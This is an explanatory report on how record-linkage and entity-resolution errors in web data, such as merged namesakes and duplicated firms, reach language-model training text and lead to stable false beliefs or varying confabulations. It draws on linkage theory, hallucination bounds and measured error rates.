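# How entity-resolution errors in web data shape the false beliefs and confabulations of language models

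## What entity resolution is and how its errors reach a language model

Entity resolution means deciding which records, in one database or several, refer to the same real thing. A hospital does it when it joins a patient's files from two clinics. A census office does it when it notices that a student's parents and her university have both counted her. Statisticians mostly call it "record linkage", and computer scientists have half a dozen other names for it, including deduplication and data matching. In *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data*, Christophides, Efthymiou and colleagues (2019) still call it a challenging problem after several decades of research. It matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from web text, and a good deal of that text comes from databases in which somebody has already joined the records, correctly or not.

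### Names and the things they stand for

An *entity* is one particular thing in the world, such as a person, firm, product or place. A *record* is a set of facts that a database or page presents as being about one entity. A *mention* is any word or phrase that refers to an entity, such as a full name, a nickname or "the coach".

Suppose two men are called Erik Sandvall. One was born in 1994 and swam backstroke for Norway. The other was born in 1968 and coaches a second-division football club in Sweden. If a sports database merges their files, it will list one Erik Sandvall, born in 1968, who swam for Norway and now coaches football. This is a *conflation*, in which facts about two or more entities are stored or told as facts about one. Each fact in the entry is true of somebody, so the entry can pass a casual check.

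A *split*, or duplicate, is the opposite error, in which one entity is recorded as two or more. For example, a business directory might list the same (invented) pump maker both as "Halden Pump Works", with 340 employees, and as "HPW Industrial Ltd", with an outdated figure of 90. A conflation usually starts with a *false match*, a link between records of different entities, and a split with a *missed match*, a failure to link records of the same entity. Linkage software can generally reduce one kind of matching error only by making more of the other.

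Both errors arise because names and entities do not correspond one to one. Many entities may share a name, which makes them *namesakes*. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, cite a 2009 study of MEDLINE, the US index of life-science articles, which found 15,980 publications by authors named "J. Lee" among 15.3 million. More than two thirds of all authors in the index shared their name with at least one other author. Binette and Steorts also print a few lines from the voter roll of Durham County, North Carolina, including two entries for women with the same first and last name, aged 54 and 56, at different addresses. From the roll alone, it is hard to tell whether these are one voter who moved or two people.

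An entity may also have many names. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) describes one disease that four medical vocabularies list as breast carcinoma, breast cancer, malignant neoplasm of breast and Breast Neoplasms. A database that doesn't merge these names stores them as four separate diseases, so a search for drugs linked to "breast cancer" misses any linked only to the other three names. Spelling is a poor guide to whether two names refer to the same entity. In *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news, Bhupinder Singh and Bhupendra Singh are two people, while Lalu Prasad and Lalu Prasad Yadav are one politician. A rule that counted differing letters would merge the first pair before the second.

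According to *Biomedical Knowledge Composition*, a false split leaves redundant entries and incomplete information, whereas a false merge adds wrong facts that spread through queries and machine-learning models. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but a split can also mislead. For example, anyone who asks how many people HPW Industrial employs gets an outdated number for a firm that does not exist separately.

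Once software has merged matching records, the match is hard to see. Binette and Steorts describe the usual process as a pipeline. The software first converts the fields of different files to a common format, then sorts records into blocks so that it compares only plausible pairs, then decides which records in each block belong together. Finally, it merges each group into one representative record, a step they call canonicalization. A match that the software rated at 60 percent can then look the same as one it rated at 99 percent. Binette and Steorts warn that analysts who ignore this uncertainty reach overconfident conclusions. A web page that displays the merged record normally leaves out the uncertainty too.

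### How a model picks up facts from text

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. In pre-training, the main stage of training, developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, the procedure lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. This sum has no term for whether a sentence is true or which Erik Sandvall it is about. Because a name is just a run of tokens, only the surrounding words can distinguish the swimmer from the coach.

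A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. A model acquires this knowledge gradually. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, and tracked the probability the model gave them. Each encounter raised the probability a little, and part of the gain then faded until the next encounter. Training therefore reinforces a claim many times if it appears on many pages, and it reinforces a faulty record copied by a hundred sites just as strongly as a correct one copied as often.

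Repetition does not fully determine which facts a model learns or retains. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing entities through training text, compared models at intervals during training. The models forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than a thousand passages during an interval, and learned 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer. The paper suggests that timing and the form in which the text mentions the entity may also matter. If form does matter, the number of copies of a faulty record is only a rough guide to whether a model will repeat it.

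### From a record to training text

The simplest route is through a catalogue or profile page. A shop, sports site or directory keeps records and uses a template to turn each one into a page, so the merged Sandvall entry becomes a page that lists a Norwegian swimmer's birth year as 1968. A crawler collects the page, and developers put the crawl into a training set.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much text is of this sort. The researchers used a small classifier, which imitates a larger model's labels, to sort by page format 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also measured how the mix of formats changes under two popular filters that select "high-quality" pages.

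| Page format | Share of tokens before filtering | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Content listings (catalogues, search results) | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Knowledge articles (Wikipedia and the like) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Structured data (tables, datasheets) | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

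Product pages, listings and structured data make up about a fifth of the unfiltered text. Most product pages presumably describe the right product, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the text is wrong. Filters sharply reduce the share of shop pages but raise the share of encyclopedic articles, so a model trained on filtered text depends more on whatever identity errors encyclopedias contain.

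Entity-resolution errors can also reach a model through infoboxes, the panels of facts beside Wikipedia articles. Editors write some infoboxes by hand, while others draw on Wikidata, a free database that is a sister project of Wikipedia. Infoboxes are hard to extract from Wikipedia's raw files because templates pull in content from elsewhere. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open training set of about two trillion tokens, instead used copies made from the finished pages. These copies contain all the text that readers see, so they should include the infobox entries.

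Databases also copy from one another. Lsjbot, a program by a Swedish Wikipedia contributor, has written about 4 million geography articles, most of them for the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that volunteers found grammatical and sometimes factual errors in the Cebuano pages, and blamed imperfect translation. The bot took its geographical facts from GeoNames, a database that had some 9 million entries at the time, and errors of identity can be copied the same way.

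A thread on the OpenStreetMap forum, *How should we deal with a feature that was double-mapped*, describes a split and a conflation in one Brooklyn neighbourhood. Wikidata had two entries for Red Hook Park, apparently because the English Wikipedia used its common name and a US government gazetteer used its official one, Red Hook Recreational Area. Another entry had also been named Red Hook Park, and someone had merged it into the real one, but it was in fact for Coffey Park. It took a contributor who knew both parks to sort out the entries, and they mentioned that the Cebuano Wikipedia had imported parks from GeoNames.

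Errors reach a language model most directly when database entries are turned into training text, with no web page in between. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020) describes KELM, a corpus made by using a model to rewrite the English part of Wikidata as sentences. Langlais and colleagues converted all of Wikidata, in some 300 languages, by plain substitution. An entry that links two codes through a "citizenship" property becomes "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". Each statement appears in every language for which a translation exists, so a conflated entry would become a block of false sentences repeated across those languages. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on the corpus, the smaller one on only a filtered part of it. The corpus and these models would be among the best places to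 start tracing a known database error into a model's answers.

Outsiders can see much less of what commercial models are trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, crawled reference material, private datasets from third parties and synthetic text from OpenAI's earlier models. It lists the crawled sites by category (such as "legal and government resources"), not by name. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that has found 80 such summaries and grades them, gives this one a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Data could evidently have reached GPT-6 Astra by most of the routes above, but nobody outside the company can tell whether any particular directory or database did.

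Data can also flow from language models back to the web. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) builds a database from a language model's output, which requires resolving entities again. One of its false merges combines GSettings and dconf, two related but distinct pieces of Linux software. If such a database goes online, a later crawler may well collect it.

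### Where identities get confused

The errors described so far were in the source data, but a model can mix up the two Sandvalls even if every web page keeps them apart, because the mixing can happen in the weights during training. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) observed that language models "mix up facts from distinct entities that share surface forms", or names as written. They note that a database cannot tell namesakes apart by itself either, but it can keep their facts under separate entries. In their example, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, completed "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician", "computer" and "code". These continuations belong to different things that share Turing's name, including the Turing machine.

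Razniewski and colleagues describe another error whose source is hard to trace. GPT-3 gave Warrington as Alan Turing's place of death, but he died in Wilmslow. The error may come from a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near where he was born. Razniewski and colleagues note that one cannot be certain, because a model keeps no references to the documents behind its output.

Many systems now use *retrieval*, which means they search for documents and give them to the model before it answers. A search for Erik Sandvall returns pages about both men, which then have to be sorted by person. Database researchers knew this problem well before chatbots. *Query-time Entity Resolution* (2011) uses the example of a search for a "Jon Doe" across several sources. It argues that the results are of little use until the software has grouped them by the real person they describe, and that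 it should do this quickly, even if the grouping is less accurate. A chatbot with retrieval does the grouping as part of writing its answer, and the user may never see that there were two men.

A wrong answer such as "The swimmer Erik Sandvall was born in 1968" could come from the source data, the model's weights or a misreading of retrieved pages. The answer alone does not show which, and the fix depends on it. Correcting the sports database helps only if the error was there, and only once the copies are gone too. Turning off search would prevent a reading error but would not change the weights.

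### False belief and confabulation

Models normally choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose two models are each asked ten times when the swimmer Erik Sandvall was born. The first answers 1968 every time, even when the question is reworded. This is a *false belief*, a false claim that a model gives with high probability across wordings and repeated samples. The term implies nothing about inner experience. The second model answers 1990 three times, 1987, 1992 and 1994 twice each, and 1968 once. Its wrong answers are *confabulation*, unsupported false claims that fill a gap and tend to change between samples.

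The distinction follows Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who define confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. The model answered in one sample that it regulates cell growth signalling, in another that it controls the cell's internal skeleton, and in a third that it suppresses genetic recombination. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong.

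Their measure, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes H = −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the probability. If p is estimated from simple counts and the logarithm is natural, the model above with varying answers scores about 1.56. The model that always answers 1968 scores zero, as would one that always gave the correct 1994, so repeated sampling can expose a confabulation but not a false belief.

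In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured something close to false beliefs. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all expressed the same wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples fell steeply as the models grew larger, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The test used only one wording of each question, so some of the self-consistent errors might have disappeared if the question had been rephrased.

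Tan and colleagues leave the causes of self-consistent errors open, but name misconceptions in the training data as one candidate. Llama3.1-70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. The overlap would probably be higher if most of these errors came directly from web pages that both models trained on. This is weak evidence, though, because the models differ in size and training mix.

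The meaning of "confabulation" varies between papers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an error that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects, provided the model never signals doubt. By that definition, the model that always answers 1968 is confabulating, while the one that wavers and sometimes gives the correct answer, 1994, has a "semantic illusion". The paper on semantic entropy uses "confabulation" differently, although Yarin Gal is an author of both.

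Identity errors do not always fit neatly into either false belief or confabulation. False beliefs are to be expected where many sites have copied the same conflated record, and confabulation where the training text has almost nothing about a person. But a model sampled repeatedly may also alternate between 1968 and 1994 and give no other year. This looks like confabulation, yet the training text solidly supports both years, each for a different man.

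### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers have studied the steps in this chain separately. Mathematical theory can derive what a predictor should output when facts about two people appear under the same name, but its assumptions may not hold for real web text. Audits of linked records, knowledge bases, business listings and product catalogues count the errors in the data. They are the only source of actual error rates, but they don't show whether a model learned any of those errors.

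Establishing cause and effect requires training experiments, in which researchers plant conflicting facts under one name and test what the model learns, but the text in these experiments is artificial. Tests of finished models on shared and variant names are closer to what users encounter, but they usually don't show whether an error came from a bad source or from a mix-up in the model's weights. Reported cases, such as a chatbot that attributes one person's crime to someone else with the same name, prove that the harm occurs but not how often. No published study appears to have traced a known faulty record through a training set into a model's answers.

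## What theory predicts when facts about two entities share one name

A perfectly trained language model would reproduce the frequencies in its training text, so simple arithmetic can predict its answers about the two Erik Sandvalls. Suppose the coach was born in Malmö and the swimmer in Bergen. In the training text, 100 documents contain the words "Erik Sandvall was born in" followed by a city, 90 about the coach and 10 about the swimmer.

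Let q be the probability that the model gives to Malmö after those words. Its average loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9. Raising q to 0.99 would slightly reduce the loss on the coach's documents but greatly increase it on the swimmer's, so the average loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.47 (using natural logarithms). Training therefore pushes q towards 0.9 rather than 1.

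*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the general rule. With enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation, a model's predictions should converge to the true conditional distribution, meaning true to the text. The paper writes this distribution as a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

Here x is the preceding text, y is the next token and c is a hidden variable behind the text. In the paper, c ranges over human-interpretable concepts, but it can just as well represent which Sandvall a document is about. The model then has to get right both which man the text refers to and what the training documents claim about him.

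### Two men in clean text

Given only the name, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Malmö and 0.1 to Bergen. Suppose the prompt also mentions Norway, and that such a mention is 20 times more likely in a document about the swimmer than in one about the coach. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the prompt refers to the swimmer rise from 10:90 to 200:90, a probability of about 0.69. The model would still answer Malmö about three times in ten when asked about the swimmer, even though every training document is correct.

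More or stronger clues would fix this. Two independent clues of the same strength would raise the probability of Bergen to 0.98, and a single clue would have to favour the swimmer by about 890 to 1 to reach 0.99. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) similarly treats prompts as evidence about a hidden concept behind the text. It proves, for a simplified kind of text, that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, provided each example carries enough signal to outweigh the differences between prompts and training documents.

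A model trained on clean text about namesakes should therefore give answers that vary. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, is 0.33 for the bare name and 0.62 when the prompt mentions Norway. The clue makes the answers more accurate about the swimmer but less consistent, and they become consistent again only as further clues identify him.

A system that always picks the likeliest token instead of sampling would answer Malmö every time when given only the name, which could look like a false belief about the swimmer. But mentioning Norway in the question would change the answer to Bergen, so this error fails the test of stability across wordings.

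### A merged record with thirty copies

The next case adds the faulty sports database, which has merged the two men's files, and 30 websites carry a page saying that the Norwegian swimmer Erik Sandvall was born in Malmö. The 10 correct documents about the swimmer remain, so 30 of the 40 documents labeled as being about him give the wrong city. Even a model that correctly identifies which man the question means therefore gives Malmö a probability of 0.75.

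The table shows the probability of Malmö with and without the merged pages, assuming those pages mention Norway as often as the correct documents about the swimmer do.

| What the prompt contains | Clean text | With 30 merged pages |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The name and a mention of Norway | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Enough to identify the swimmer with certainty | 0 | 0.75 |

In the formula, context changes only p(c | x), the probability that the name refers to each man. The merged pages have corrupted p(y | c), the distribution of claims about the swimmer, and more detail about him does not correct it. Context could help if it distinguished correct pages from merged ones. For example, if the merged record appears only in directories, a prompt written like a local newspaper profile might favour the correct documents, but a user asking a plain question has no reason to write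 that way.

When the probability of Malmö is 0.75, the model does not yet have a false belief in the sense used here, because about a quarter of its answers would be Bergen. The chance that 15 samples would all be Malmö is about 1%. With 300 copies against the same 10 correct documents, the probability of Malmö is 0.97, and the chance that all 15 samples would be Malmö rises to 61%. If there were no correct documents, as might well be the case for a minor athlete, even one copy would give Malmö a probability of 1.

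Systems that sharpen probabilities before sampling give the most likely answer more often. Halving the temperature, which controls the sharpening, squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, turning 0.75 into 0.9. A system that always picks the most likely token would answer Malmö every time, and unlike in the clean case, more detail about the swimmer would not change the answer. Theory therefore predicts a stable false belief when a conflated record has many copies and few correct records compete with it.

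### One firm under two names

A split is harder to quantify. Take the pump maker that a directory lists twice, once as Halden Pump Works and once as HPW Industrial Ltd with an outdated figure of 90 employees. Suppose 40 documents also state that Halden Pump Works was founded in 1921, and no document gives a founding year for HPW Industrial.

A model that matches this text would consistently answer 90 when asked how many people work at HPW Industrial, since that is the only figure printed under the name. But the training text never gives a founding year under that name, so the loss on that text does not directly determine what year the model gives. The model has to rely on patterns from other firms, perhaps the spread of founding years among engineering companies, and its answer would vary across samples. A split can thus produce a false belief where the second name has its own wrong fact,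 and confabulation where it has none.

Some documents may link the names, for example by stating that HPW Industrial is the trading name of Halden Pump Works. A model could use that sentence to apply 1921 to both names, but low loss on the training text doesn't guarantee that it will. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", a result known as the "reversal curse". If this extends to company names, a link stated in one direction may not work in the other. The argument that models lose facts when names are split is more tentative than the arithmetic for the other two cases.

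### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculations give every document equal weight, but real training often doesn't. Developers filter pages, repeat sources they value and remove duplicates. If they removed all but one of the 30 merged pages, the probability of Malmö for the clearly identified swimmer would drop from 0.75 to 1/11, or about 0.09. Removing duplicates works best when the copies are identical. If sites put the same record into their own templates, a simple duplicate filter may treat the pages as different.

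They also assume a learner that has fully matched the text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), which also models each document as having a hidden context, finds that this is hard to achieve. Unless one assumes some structure in those contexts, no model can learn at a better rate than a method that counts what follows each fixed-length run of tokens. Such a method would get very little data from ten documents about a swimmer.

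The remaining assumption is that the model does not weight its sources by reliability. The training loss has no term for truth, but training could still favour true statements if they were easier to predict than false ones.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50%.

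When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one in 59% of pairs. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. Models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. When false-rule solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model ranked the false solution higher in 90% of pairs. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, for which the correct solution kept a small advantage.

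A merged record does not clearly match either condition. The swimmer's wrong birthplace follows no rule, like a random error, but the true one, Bergen, follows no rule either. The correct solutions in the experiment do follow rules, which a model can learn from thousands of other problems, while the random errors do not. The small advantage of truth over random error probably depends on that difference, so there is little reason to expect it for birthplaces. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan", and again found no preference for the true version. Models may still favour some kinds of source, such as formal text, which is a question for experiments with conflicting facts.

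If the assumptions roughly hold, a model can match its corpus and still be wrong about the world. The model that gives Malmö a probability of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated to the pages about the swimmer, 75% of which name Malmö, but the claim is false of the man himself. A bigger model or longer training on the same text would only bring the estimate closer to 0.75.

### Why errors arise even from error-free text

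In these examples the model errs because the text is ambiguous or wrong, or lacks the fact under one of the names. The best-known theoretical result on hallucination, the field's general word for plausible falsehoods from a model, starts from text with no errors. It comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which opens with a question about Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

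Their argument compares writing valid statements with recognising them. They divide all plausible strings into a valid set V and an error set E, and assume that the training text comes only from V. They then set a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random, and the task is to tell which are which. Any language model can take this test if one reads its probabilities as verdicts, so that a string counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The result is a lower bound on the share of the model's output that is wrong:

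err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first term is twice the misclassification rate on the test. The second is small when a prompt has many more wrong answers than valid ones. For one person's birthday, E contains 364 wrong dates and V contains the correct date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005. With many prompts, the bound uses the largest V and the smallest E.

The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Training should make δ small, because if the model's total were too high or too low, multiplying the probabilities of those strings by one common factor and rescaling would lower the loss.

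To see how the proof works, suppose that the valid strings the model fails to recognise make up 30% of the training distribution, and that the rest of the distribution lies above the threshold. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its own probability below the threshold. Each valid string there gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, which is tiny, and nearly all of the 30% must go to errors. In the test, where half of the items are training examples, the same valid strings account for a misclassification rate of 15%, which explains the factor of two.

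The bound applies to calibrated models trained on finite text, and Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable for every system. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by replaying documents from its error-free training set, but it would then be bad at matching the distribution of text, which pre-training rewards. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would also make no errors, but learning to do so would take a prohibitive amount of data.

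How large the error rate must be depends on what there is to learn. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can recognise a misspelling it has never seen. Birthdays follow none. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the *singleton rate*, sr, the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

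err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. The singleton rate appears because of an estimate due to Alan Turing. If many of the things in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all, and the share of singletons estimates the probability that the next draw will be something new. The errors in question are about facts that the sample missed. The facts seen once show how many of those to expect.

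According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has had only pre-training) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is looser. With δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% for a billion training examples, but only about 8% for a million, because the correction for sample size is still 0.12. The bound cannot be improved by much when there are many training examples, since the paper also describes an algorithm whose error rate is no higher than roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once.

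The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or answers such as "I don't know". In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the earlier version with simple models that predict each item of a film record from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate can stay below the share of facts seen once because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

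The theory explains what this report calls confabulation, errors like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave. The model has to spread probability over dates it cannot tell apart, so repeated samples will usually disagree.

### Faulty data and the bound

A conflated record violates the theory's first assumption, that the training distribution contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of error and cite studies in which models repeated false claims from their training data. They do not analyze this cause formally because they consider the statistics self-evident. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds only that errors in the data may be expected to raise the error rate.

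If a share η of the training distribution is false, a model that matches that distribution perfectly produces falsehoods at rate η, however much data it has. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise finds that any noise rate above zero sets a floor on the risk of hallucination, even with infinite data. But η is an average over the whole corpus, so it is a poor guide to the error rate for any one person. The false share might be 1% overall but 75% among statements about the swimmer's birthplace.

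Whether repeating the merged record counts as hallucination also depends on the definition. Some researchers define hallucination as a false claim, others as a claim with no basis in the training data. Kalai and colleagues note that their bound covers both, because a false claim cannot have a basis in error-free text. With the merged record in the training set, the two definitions give different results, since "The swimmer Erik Sandvall was born in Malmö" is false but is supported by 30 pages. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 framework has no semantic notion of truth and counts whatever the document distribution contains as fact. A model that repeated the merged record would not be hallucinating by that standard.

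Clean text about namesakes falls outside the theory for another reason. The bound from facts seen once assumes each question has one correct answer, but "Where was Erik Sandvall born?" has two. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, using the example of a user who asks about "phones" but means landlines. Their definition of error depends only on the prompt and the response, so giving the birthplace of the wrong Sandvall does not count as an error.

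Identity errors can also distort the singleton rate. If one page gives the pump maker's founding year under the name Halden Pump Works and another gives it under HPW Industrial, a count by name finds two questions that each appear once, although the text states the fact twice. This raises the singleton rate, whereas conflation can lower it. If the swimmer's birthplace appears in a single correct document, it is a singleton. When 30 copies of the merged record are added, the question appears 31 times, so the singleton rate falls, but the probability of the wrong city rises from near zero to 0.97.

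Miao and Kearns fine-tuned a small model, T5-Small, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. This reduced hallucinations by about 40%, apparently because the model concentrated its probability on what it had seen most. In two GPT-2 models, repetition helped only at the start of training. Every biography in the training set counted as true. Widely copied web records are repeated in a similar way, but nobody has first checked that each one describes a single person.

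## Error rates of record linkage where the truth is known

To measure how often record linkage mixes up two people, researchers need records for which they already know each person's identity. They have such records for some patients, scientists and inventors, and trained reviewers have approximated them for old censuses. The measured error rates range from well under 1% to more than a third, depending largely on the data available about each person and the method used to match records.

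### How software scores a pair of records

Suppose a sports federation and a results website each hold one record for each of the same million athletes, and the website's operators want to join the two files. The software first puts the names and dates in a common format. Comparing every record in one file with every record in the other would then take 10¹² comparisons, so the software compares only records in the same block, such as those with the same birth year.

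Blocking permanently loses some matches. If the federation has the wrong birth year for the swimmer Erik Sandvall, his two records go into different blocks and the software never compares them. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) used public data to test a linkage system built at Walmart. On a set of music records, a single search index failed to retrieve 2.3% of the true pairs, and adjusting the later matching step could not recover them.

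Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method for scoring the remaining pairs in 1969. For each field, m is the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. m is below 1 because people move, change their names and make typing errors. Agreement on a field adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

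Take a pair of records with the same surname and birth year but different cities:

| Field | m | u | Result | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | agrees | 950 | +9.9 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.0125 | agrees | 76 | +6.2 |
| City | 0.8 | 0.05 | disagrees | 0.21 | −2.2 |
| Total | | | | about 15,200 | +13.9 |

This combination of results is about 15,200 times as probable for two records of one athlete as for records of two different athletes. But only a million of the 10¹² possible pairs are true matches, so the odds of a match before any comparison are about one to a million. Multiplying these odds by 15,200 gives 0.0152 to 1, a match probability of about 1.5%. If the cities also agreed, the probability would still be only 54%. Blocking by birth year would not help, because it raises the starting odds 76-fold but agreement on birth year then no longer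 counts as evidence.

Sharing a rare surname is stronger evidence of a match than sharing a common one, so well-designed systems use a separate u for each name. Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree independently of one another. Two different athletes called Sandvall are more likely to come from the same town than two athletes picked at random, so the sum can overstate the evidence that two records describe one person.

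### Where to draw the line

The software then links each pair that scores above a chosen threshold. Researchers usually judge the result by two measures. *Pairwise precision* is the share of linked pairs that refer to the same entity, so false matches lower it. *Pairwise recall* is the share of true pairs that the software linked, so missed matches lower it.

Suppose both files also give the day and month of birth, which agree for 95% of true matches and for one in 365 of the other pairs. If the fields are independent and blocking loses nothing, three possible thresholds give these results:

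| Lowest score accepted | Pairs that qualify | False links | Missed matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | All four fields agree | 1,700 | 314,100 | 99.8% | 68.6% |
| 22 | The city may differ | 34,200 | 142,600 | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| 18 | The city or the birth year may differ, but not both | 169,500 | 106,500 | 84.1% | 89.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 28 to 22 adds about 171,500 true matches and 32,500 false links. Lowering it further to 18 adds only 36,100 more true matches, along with another 135,300 false links. Fellegi and Sunter proposed using two thresholds and having a clerk review the pairs that fall between them. Widening the gap between the thresholds reduces both kinds of error but requires more labour, which is hard to provide for a directory with millions of entries.

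### Large files and chains of links

At the strictest threshold, the software wrongly links fewer than two in every billion pairs of different athletes, but this still produces 1,700 false links. A low error rate can also produce many false links when software looks for duplicates within one database. A database of n records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million records form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a false-match rate of one in a billion gives about 500 false links. Doubling the database gives about 2,000, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records.

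One false link can also affect far more than two records. The last step of linkage, clustering, turns linked pairs into groups, and the simplest method treats A and C as a match whenever A matches B and B matches C. Pavani and colleagues give the example of an invented restaurant, Sakura Sushi. One record has a Portland address and phone number, another has a Seattle address and phone number, and a third has only the name. The third record contradicts neither of the others, so the matcher links it to both, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88. The clustering step then merges the Portland and Seattle records, although the matcher never compared them directly.

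Whether chaining hurts or helps depends on how precise the pairwise matching was. Pavani and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect result. On a benchmark of 5 million records, where half of the linked pairs were wrong beforehand, chaining reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. On a set of 1,879 publication records, where 98.6% of the linked pairs were correct beforehand, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 because it joined groups of records that the strict pairwise matching had left separate.

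Their remedy is to compare representatives of two groups before merging them, and to block the merge if any comparison fails. On the large benchmark, this kept F1 at 0.667. *TransClean* (2025) uses the same kind of check to find false links after they have been made. It runs the matcher on pairs that are connected only through a chain, and many rejections within a group suggest that it contains a false link. Large groups are easier to test this way because they imply more pairs, while a wrong merge of two short records leaves few pairs to check.

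### Patients and census households

English hospital statistics use fixed rules to give each patient one identifier. To share an identifier, two records must agree on sex, date of birth and one of the following: the National Health Service (NHS) number, the hospital's own patient number together with the postcode, or the postcode alone if the NHS numbers do not conflict. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) applied these rules to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*. The units' registry had its own patient identifiers, which staff had reviewed by hand.

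The rules made 176 false matches, 0.2% of the admissions that should not have matched, and missed 3,609 true matches, 4.1% of those that should have. An NHS number was missing in about three quarters of the false matches. The designers had mainly wanted to avoid false matches, so the rules missed more true ones, which made the readmission rate look 3.8% lower than it was. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues expect more errors in the national hospital data, where the records are less accurate than in the registry.

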